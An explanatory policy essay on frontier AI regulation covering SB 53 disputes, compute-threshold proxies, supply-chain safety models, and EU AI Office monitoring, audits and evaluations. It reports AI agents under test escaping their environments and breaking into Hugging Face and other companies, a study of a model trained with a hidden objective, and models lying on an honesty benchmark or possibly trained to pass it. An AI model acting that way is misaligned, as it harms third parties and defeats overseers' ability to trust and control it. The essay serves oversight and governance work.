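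The first public dispute under SB 53 was about an unclear promise. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, described the model as the most capable yet for coding agents. According to Nolan, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The framework requires special safeguards against such models deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

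OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report released with the model had clarified its intent. It also said that the model had completed its full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that its internal experts had confirmed this finding. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out such autonomy because an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for it. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

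To win a case on these facts, the state would have to show that the Midas Project's reading of the framework is correct. If the court preferred OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to show that the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI says it has no definitive way to assess. The promise is very hard to enforce because OpenAI wrote it, explained it when releasing the model, and judged whether the model met the condition. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a company may honestly fail to notice an ambiguity until a model first triggers the clause.

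The Midas Project's fallback argument was that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. A legislature could write this into law by requiring regulators and courts to disregard clarifications made after release. It could also tell courts to read ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them, as they often do with insurance policies. Companies might respond by promising less, so these rules would work best alongside a list of topics that every framework must cover.

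A company can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. One reasonable argument for the change is that a developer that pauses alone may just let a less careful rival overtake it. But an enforcer would now have to prove both that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate and that it had a significant lead. SB 53 holds a company to its current framework but lets the company weaken that framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

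Regulators could review frameworks before they take effect. Canada approves fish processors' safety plans in advance, whereas the United States checks them afterwards. Coglianese and Lazer think early review helps most when the criteria are unclear or when firms might treat planning as a paper exercise. Early review costs more per firm, but there are only a few frontier developers.

### When a proxy stops tracking its purpose

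Even a precise rule can fail if it regulates the wrong thing. Lawmakers often can't define what they care about, so they regulate a proxy that is easier to define and usually correlates with it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls a rule misspecified when its proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. Such a rule may cover too little, too much or both.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 covered too little. It banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth", but the Soviet Union developed a system that sent missiles into an orbital path and brought them down before they completed a full circle, so they were never technically in orbit. The system could evade the American early-warning network of the time, and the two countries didn't agree to ban it until 1979.

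A good proxy can also become outdated as technology changes. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. It had to raise the threshold repeatedly, to 85,000 million in 2000. By then buyers could link ordinary computers together to outperform most supercomputers, so the threshold no longer kept computing power from anyone, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

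AI laws that apply above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ training operations have a similar weakness. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. Cheaper computation also brings more developers above it, including some whose models are no longer near the frontier. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators use technical proxies sparingly and consider the alternatives. A compute threshold is attractive because an enforcer can check it against records. "Highly capable" is closer to what legislators care about, but a company could dispute for years whether its model qualifies.

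Stating the purpose in the law helps courts interpret a proxy sensibly, although there is little empirical evidence on how well such clauses work. Periodic reviews can catch a failing proxy, but agencies often treat them as a formality. Revising the rules quickly may matter more. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to fall outside the rules. The government took a year to restrict the modified versions, and it waived the usual 30-day wait before the new rule took effect.

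### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A drafter also has to decide which companies to bind. A frontier developer often sells access to its model to other firms, which adapt it and build products. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how setting a minimum safety level only for the finished products could reduce safety, even though those products are what reach the public.

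In their simplest model, the regulator announces the minimum, the two companies agree on how to share the revenue, the developer invests in safety, and the product firm then adds to it. Let x be the safety level that the developer reaches and y the final level. Assume that the product earns revenue equal to y, that the companies split it evenly, and that each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Their profits are

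Developer: y/2 − x²

Product firm: y/2 − (y − x)²

The product firm moves last, so we start with its choice. Each extra unit of safety earns it half a unit of revenue but costs more than the one before. It does best by adding 0.25, whatever the developer did. The developer can predict this, and also does best by adding 0.25. Without regulation, final safety is 0.50 and each company earns 0.1875.

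Suppose that the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.40, which is below the 0.50 it reached without the rule. The developer can now do nothing and leave the product firm to reach 0.40 by itself. That costs the firm 0.16 and brings it 0.20, so it stays in business with a profit of 0.04. The developer gets 0.20 for no work, which is more than the 0.1875 it made before, and final safety falls to 0.40. Without the rule, the developer would have made only 0.125 by doing nothing, because the product firm would have stopped at 0.25.

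| Rule | Safety from developer | Safety from product firm | Final safety | Developer's profit | Product firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Product must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, product must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, one between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and one a little above 0.50 increases it. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this shape, some weak minimum on the product firm alone will reduce safety however the companies share the revenue, unless one of them takes it all. Setting a minimum for the developer as well prevents this. If the developer had to reach at least 0.25, final safety would return to 0.50 even with the weak minimum on the product firm.

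The last row of the table shows that stricter rules on both companies can also raise both companies' profits. Without a rule on the product firm, the developer would not choose 0.50, because the product firm would add only 0.25 and the developer's profit would be 0.125. With rules on both, each company can rely on the other to do its part.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, examines a similar supply chain and finds no backfiring. In Tsoy's model, several product firms compete, and each wants to reach a certain total level of safety. If that total is 10 and the developer supplies 4, each firm adds 6. If the developer supplies nothing, each firm adds 10. A legal minimum of 8 therefore gives the developer no new opportunity to cut its effort, because the firms would make up the difference even without the rule. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the product firm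 adds 0.25 without a rule, whatever the developer does, so it compensates for the developer's neglect only when a rule requires it to.

This difference comes from assumptions about costs and benefits. Laufer and colleagues assume that every unit of safety brings in the same revenue and that each company's safety work gets more expensive as it does more. In Tsoy's model, safety work means collecting training data at a constant price, and each additional piece prevents fewer accidents than the last, so the firm stops at a particular total.

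The effect of a minimum also depends on how the developer is paid. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer receives a share of revenue, so it bears none of the extra cost that it shifts to the product firm. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate the developer's fee after it has invested, and the fee depends on what the product firm has left after paying for safety. A developer that leaves more of the work to its customers therefore can't charge them as much, and even a minimum above the firms' preferred total doesn't lead it to invest less.

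Even without a rule, product firms might make up for a careless developer on the problems that Tsoy has in mind. For example, if a travel agency's chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice, the agency can train it further on its own data. But Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The agency can't prevent someone from stealing the developer's weights, and it is unlikely to discover that the underlying model can attack a power grid. For those risks, it is safer to bind the developer directly, as the EU, California and New York do. Like Tsoy, Laufer and colleagues assume perfect enforcement, so neither model covers a firm like Alder that meets the minimum only on paper.

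### Checking a draft for loopholes

Suppose a drafter has written: "A developer shall test each new model for dangerous cyber capability before release." She could check it as follows.

1. **Write down the purpose.** Here it is to learn what a well-funded attacker could do with the model. If she includes this in the text, a court can use it to interpret the word "test".

2. **Mark every word that stands in for something harder to define.** A company might call a new model an update, or let its own staff use the model for months before "release".

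3. **Ask someone to comply as cheaply as possible.** A former company lawyer or tester would be a good choice. Alder's two days of old exercises satisfy this draft completely.

4. **For each shortcut, find the evidence that would prove it.** Logs would reveal a low token cap, so the rule should require companies to keep them. No log would reveal a tester's lack of imagination.

5. **Decide who interprets unclear terms, and by when.** If the developer has to interpret anything, it should file its interpretation before testing starts.

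6. **Work out how other companies will react.** A developer may leave work to its customers if the rule binds only them, or split a model into parts supplied by different companies.

7. **Plan how to change the numbers.** The drafter can let the regulator update them without a new law, and require a review whenever models solve nearly all of the standard exercises.

The revised clause might read: "Before anyone outside the testing team uses a new or updated model, the developer shall estimate what a well-funded attacker could do with it. The developer shall record the model version, tools, exercises and token budget used, give reasons for each choice, and keep the logs for five years." Under this wording, Alder would have to explain why it reused old exercises on default settings, and the regulator could challenge that explanation without first finding the capability Alder missed.

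## Monitoring developers from outside

Requiring a company to keep logs achieves little if nobody reads them. An outside monitor's methods range from reading what a company publishes to stationing someone inside it. The more intrusive methods reveal more but require more staff and skill, and each still lets a company like Alder satisfy the monitor without searching any harder for danger.

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, has most of these tools and has begun to use them. Its power to enforce the AI Act against these developers began on August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

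### Published reports

Anyone can compare the promises in a company's safety framework with the claims in its system card, the report it publishes with a new model. The Midas Project built its complaint against OpenAI this way. But companies choose what to include in both documents.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the social network X's three annual reports assessed Grok, the AI chatbot built into the platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, users used Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse spread on the network. One of X's reports had classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was legally part of X's service or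 a related system, so the reports should have covered it. The European Commission is investigating.

Other omissions are harder to spot because they concern a developer's decisions, such as what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Alder might then have to say why it stopped testing after two days. It could still answer vaguely that "testing was sufficient for our purposes", so the scheme would probably need a fixed list of specific answers, such as "the schedule ran out" or "a larger budget no longer changed the result".

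### Incident reports

A regulator learns from incident reports about failures that no test predicted. The EU Code of Practice gives developers two to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm.

Incidents in the summer of 2026 triggered this duty. Two OpenAI models under test generated more than 700 agents that together broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said both developers had informed them before going public. The AI Office could not yet fine anyone, so the companies deserve credit for the early warnings.

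By November the Commission was less satisfied. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the AI Office had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. This is the main weakness of incident reporting. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the company discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

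A developer that monitors badly is required to file fewer reports, so a low number of reports isn't evidence of safety. Reports from victims help correct for this, but only when the victim detects the attack and can tell whose model carried it out.

### Information requests

The regulator can use an information request to ask for what the company hasn't volunteered. Accounts differ on when the AI Office sent its first requests and whether companies had to answer them.

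The date to use for the AI Office's first information requests is August 24, which Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model providers in the EU, and his date fits the press coverage. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies had already been sent requests, which rules out the August 29 date in a law firm's article on Mondaq.

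The requests were binding, though their heading, "Simple request for information", raised doubt about this. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The Mondaq article explains that the AI Act makes a similar distinction for certain AI systems, but that the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models for ignoring a request, which comes under Article 91. Virkkunen had already said that requests would become "mandatory" in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

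One set of requests, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered how they secure their models, use outside experts to test them and monitor them after release. The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In an October interview carried by Rhein-Zeitung (2026), Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests.

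Some headlines then announced an investigation of the two American companies, including Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, but the article itself describes the requests for information. On November 9, Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as something the Commission could open later.

All the companies had answered the first requests by then, and the AI Office was analysing the replies, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On November 6 it had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic alone, asking how many incidents had occurred, which affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed afterwards. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

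These questions are better than the first set because a wrong answer is easier to expose. If OpenAI reported four incidents in Europe and a fifth victim came forward, the AI Office would have evidence that the count was wrong. A company can much more easily satisfy a question about how it uses outside experts. Alder could truthfully reply that a specialist firm had tested the model, and not mention how little access it gave the firm.

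In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties in the EU's rules depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. The AI Office could start by asking for raw logs instead of descriptions, though it would need staff who can assess the logs.

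### Whistleblowers and complaints

An employee can tell a regulator things that aren't in any document, such as that a manager ended a test as soon as the results looked worrying. She may also know which log to ask for, so one tip can make an information request far more productive.

The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the businesses that build products on a developer's model. Downstream providers have a legal right to complain that a developer has broken the AI Act, and a well-supported complaint can lead the AI Office to open an inquiry. But downstream providers can observe only the model's behavior and can't see how the developer tested it, and they may be reluctant to accuse a supplier they depend on.

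Employees can only report problems they notice. If everyone at Alder thinks two days of testing is normal, nobody will report it. Whistleblowers' legal protection also has gaps. SB 53's main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a sham test may have less protection than the person who ran it. An employee in San Francisco who reports her employer to EU regulators would probably have to rely on American law if it fired her.

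SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to any employee who reports a concern through it. Alder could comply by setting up an inbox and sending a monthly message that the matter is under review. It could also limit what its testers know by splitting a test among several contractors who each see only one part.

### Third-party audits

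An auditor can check a company's claims against non-public records. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company supplies. Higher levels give the auditor deeper access to non-public information and require less trust in the company. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends level 1 as the starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

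Such labels would make it harder for Alder to present a short review of one model as an examination of the whole company. But they don't determine who chooses the auditor, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this is very important.

Gujarat required many polluting plants to commission environmental audits, and each plant picked and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 plants over two years. They assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers visited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were. The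 other plants stayed under the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in the smoke. Independent measurements found that 59% did. The false readings tended to cluster just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was in breach. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. In response, plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show how much each contributed.

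Two of the changes would transfer to AI quite easily. A regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to. The other two relied on a measurement that a second engineer could repeat at the same chimney. An AI regulator can repeat parts of an audit, for example by rerunning its exercises with the same token budget, but it has no instrument that measures how dangerous a model is. If it paid auditors for accuracy, it would have to judge their findings against another expert's opinion, and they might learn to give the conventional answer.

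Few people or firms are competent to audit AI developers, and some of them earn money from the developers they would examine. Assigning auditors at random helps less if all of them hope for contracts from the same companies.

Several governments are moving towards audits. Illinois will require them from 2028, and California has opted for a registry of auditors. A registry lets the public see who the auditors are, and it can deter bad work if the state is willing to remove auditors from the list. But it doesn't by itself stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor.

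Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press) and other news reports describe commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on October 4 he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". If each company selects its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat, except that the companies will not have the legal duty that Gujarat's plants had.

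Even with an independent auditor, Alder could make the audit easy to pass by defining its scope narrowly. An auditor who has agreed to check only whether Alder followed its own framework can issue a clean report without assessing whether the framework is strict enough.

### The regulator's own evaluations

A regulator that doubts a developer's documents can test the model directly. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to do this when its information requests have not produced enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

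The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. As written, it gives the Commission strong powers. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, and can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation, which would stop Alder from supplying a model that refuses half the questions.

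The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise the developer could learn which questions the evaluators ask and train the model to do well on those alone.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work, so here the regulator picks the examiner, as in the Gujarat experiment. When it judges their independence, it has to consider any contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts are not banned, and a ban may be impractical given how few qualified people there are. A developer can object to an expert.

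A regulator needs more than access to test a model well. AISI's experiments with token budgets showed how much a result can depend on the tester's choices, and a regulator that tests the way Alder does will get the same result as Alder. The developer usually knows best how to get the highest performance from its model. Alder could hand over everything the decision lists without mentioning a scaffold that doubles the success rate, because the AI Office can't ask for a tool it doesn't know exists.

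Staff therefore matter as much as legal powers. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, while The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put the total at around 125 in October. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. The AI Office has since gained a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, who works on verifying and controlling AI-enabled systems.

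Before August, the EU had to rely on developers' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer. At that point, the UK's AISI was the only public body that had tested Mythos. The EU later tested it too, but only after months of delay caused by American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. A fine on Anthropic would not help much if the US government were withholding the model.

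#### Models that are still in testing

The summer's incidents happened during tests, before the models had reached the market. It is unclear whether the AI Office can examine such tests, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release (SpringLex). Four members of the European Parliament, including the AI Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, argue that current rules don't apply to the testing phase. Lawyers have raised similar doubts (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*; Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

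The Commission reads the Act more broadly. One official told the press that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. That reading is plausible, since an exemption for research doesn't obviously cover an attack on somebody else's servers, but no court has ruled on it yet. Even if the Commission wins, it will gain access to such a model only after the escape, when the most useful time to examine the test environment has passed.

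For models closer to release, the Commission has a faster option. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, it can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. In the ordinary process, the AI Office asks for information, evaluates the model, requests changes under Article 93 and, if it intends to fine the developer, gives it at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

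### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months or years. She can see the tests the team abandoned, the draft the lawyers rewrote and the argument over whether to delay a launch. No other monitoring method comes as close to showing how much effort Alder makes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, and committed his company to accepting them whether or not others did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Hungary wants to go further and put EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026) and UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* report that Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, called for an international agreement on safe AI development when EU ministers met on December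 1.

The pledges and the Hungarian idea differ mainly in who can end the arrangement. A company that invites an evaluator can decline to invite her again, and she will know this when she decides how hard to press the company. A public inspector doesn't depend on the company's approval in the same way, but she may still grow too close to its staff after years of working alongside them. The American nuclear regulator stations resident inspectors at power plants and has long moved them between sites for this reason.

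Alder could accept an embedded evaluator without giving up much. It could give her a desk and a badge but exclude her from the meetings where staff make decisions, or have her sign a confidentiality agreement that prevents her from telling the regulator what she saw. A useful pledge would specify who selects the evaluator, which systems and meetings she can enter, to whom she may report and what she may publish without permission. She would still miss a lot, because one person can't follow hundreds of staff, and a team that wants privacy can talk elsewhere.

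### Choosing what to inspect

No monitor can examine everything, so it has to decide where to look. Research on factories and workplaces gives some guidance.

California's workplace safety agency chose some employers in high-hazard industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell 26% more. The study found no detectable loss of jobs or sales. Because the inspections were assigned at random, the difference is unlikely to reflect inspectors' habit of visiting workplaces where safety is already poor.

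More inspections don't always help much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) studied 960 industrial plants in Gujarat. The regulator roughly doubled the inspection rate at half of them, assigning the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose, because inspectors already had a good idea of which plants were worst. Using their own judgement, they visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit the dirtiest ten times. The paper uses a model to estimate that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

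These results are compatible. An inspection can improve safety at an average workplace and still do much more good at a bad one. But targeting depends on useful prior information, and Gujarat's inspectors knew their plants well. An AI regulator has tips, incident reports and news coverage, and a developer with weak monitoring will generate little of these. The regulator should probably target most of its effort but keep some visits random, so that a company can't avoid attention by staying quiet.

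There are few enough frontier developers that the regulator can look at all of them every year, so it can pick tests at random rather than companies. Suppose Alder runs 200 safety tests in a year, and 20 of them are so shallow that a proper rerun would give a clearly different result. If the regulator reruns ten tests chosen at random, it has about a 66% chance of catching at least one shallow test. If it reruns 30, the chance is about 97%. For this to work, Alder must not know in advance which tests the regulator will choose, and it must have kept the logs and the exact version of the model.

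The outcome measure is the hardest part of these studies to copy. Researchers could tell whether the inspections had worked by counting injuries and sampling smoke. An AI regulator that doubled its inspections would have no comparable measure. It could count escapes and break-ins, but better monitoring would raise the count at first, and the catastrophes that the rules mainly exist to prevent are too rare to count.

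A partial substitute is to create a case where somebody knows the right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. A regulator could use exercises like this to test auditors before relying on them and to check how much access they need. It would have to keep inventing new flaws, because auditors who had seen the old ones would know what to look for.

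## Telling real safety effort from paperwork

An assessor who can read a developer's logs and question its staff still has to judge whether the developer did its safety work in earnest. A developer that only wants to look careful also produces logs, reports and signatures, and may produce more of them than one whose testers spend their time looking for dangers.

### Ritualism in nursing homes

Nursing-home inspectors have faced this problem for decades. Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007), in *Regulating Aged Care*, use the term "ritualism" for when an organisation follows the procedures a regulator requires but loses sight of their purpose. Its records can become excellent while care stays poor. *Regulating Aged Care* compares 20 years of regulation in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and finds that gaming and ritualism held back safety and quality of life more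 than open defiance of regulators did.

Suppose a nursing home must turn its bedridden residents every two hours to prevent pressure sores, and must record each turn. A tired nurse may fill in the whole chart at the end of her shift. If the home must also provide activities, its attendance sheet may include a resident who slept through one. This can happen without bad intent, and the staff may sincerely believe that a complete file is what good care requires.

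Inspectors detect this by checking the residents as well as the chart. A fresh pressure sore is evidence against a chart that shows a resident was always turned on schedule, and residents can often tell an inspector what their days are like. From 1987, Australian inspectors judged homes against 31 broad outcomes for residents and relied heavily on talking to them. American inspectors had hundreds of more specific rules to check, which left less time for talking to residents.

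An AI assessor can rerun a test, or ask a tester, without his manager in the room, what he would have tried with another week. Someone who searched hard for problems can usually answer at length. She can also look for the abandoned ideas, failed runs and arguments over results that real work leaves behind, and should examine a file more closely if it shows none of them.

### Indicators of effort and how to fake them

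The share of **staff and computing power** that a developer gives to safety is an obvious indicator of real effort, but outsiders can rarely obtain it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has experts grade AI companies for its *AI Safety Index*. Its survey of nine companies for the 2026 index included a question on the size of their safety teams. Five companies responded, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". It described that team's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards).

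A company can quickly raise its safety headcount by relabelling the engineers who make its chatbot politer, so the survey is right to ask companies to separate such work from long-term research. A company can adjust its reported share of computing power for safety just as easily, because it chooses what to count as safety and what total to divide it by. An assessor with access to the job queue can learn more by checking whose work waits when chips run short.

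**Time allowed to testers.** Two companies told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester was "more than two weeks". The next answer they could have chosen was more than three weeks, so both presumably fell short of the twenty business days that the EU Code recommends. A company can also allow enough time but restrict the testing, by providing an early version of the model or limiting how many questions testers may ask. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reported capping outside testers' use, though at higher levels than for ordinary customers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind cited technical feasibility.

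The timing of tests matters too. OpenAI reported that outside testers finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Their findings could still affect the public release, but they came too late to protect against anything the model might do while OpenAI's own staff were using it.

**Elicitation.** An assessor can ask for a graph of the model's success rate against the token budget. If the rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the testers probably stopped too early. But Alder could produce a reassuringly flat line by running a large token budget on exercises the model already solves. Such exercises are easy to find. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that their recent models solve nearly all standard hacking puzzles.

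**Tests before and after safeguards.** Testing a model before safeguards are added measures what an attacker could do after getting past them, while testing it afterwards measures how hard they are to get past. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues show why a developer needs both tests. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

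| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

The first test alone would have grouped GPT-4o with o1, and the second alone would have grouped o1 with Gemini. These models are now old, and the experiment was a demonstration rather than a safety assessment. A company can fake the results of the two tests by running the "before" test on a model that still refuses questions, or the "after" test with clumsy attacks. The assessor should check which version of the model each test used and who carried out the attacks.

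A company that reports no unfavourable results has either searched badly or left something out. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says it is hard to be confident whether the model passes the company's threshold for helping to produce known chemical or biological weapons. Such admissions are a good sign, but a company that knows assessors value them can disclose small flaws while hiding large ones.

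A company can also edit what outside testers found. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over what their model reports include about outside tests. This control doesn't necessarily distort the findings. METR, an independent evaluator, published its own findings on an OpenAI model and noted that the company's review had not changed its conclusions. An assessor with access to the testers' original report can compare it with the published summary.

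Decisions that changed because of a safety finding are harder to fake than paperwork because they usually cost money. Meta found that its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and it released the model only with safeguards it judged sufficient.

xAI responded differently to an awkward result. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes how the company promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%. xAI may have made that model more honest, or it may have trained it until it passed the test. An assessor could find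 out by asking fresh questions of the same sort.

A company can fake a changed decision by announcing a release date it never meant to keep and then "delaying" for safety. It can also soften a finding so that it doesn't have to change its decision. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said the framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the alternative was a ruinous slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, an assessor should read drafts as well as final reports, and check whether the company set its threshold before it saw the score.

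### When published tests don't support the claim

A developer can run many careful tests and publish them all without supporting its conclusion, most simply by testing a different model from the one it releases.

Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 on February 12, 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, whose article draws on the Midas Project's monitoring, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the company said that it had also run further evaluations and that these confirmed the launch was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running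 on this new model all along.

If Google's second reply is accurate, Google ran the tests but failed to publish them. Otherwise, it may have released a much stronger model relying on its predecessor's test results. Outsiders can't tell which happened, but an assessor inside the company could find out in minutes by checking the dates and version numbers in the logs.

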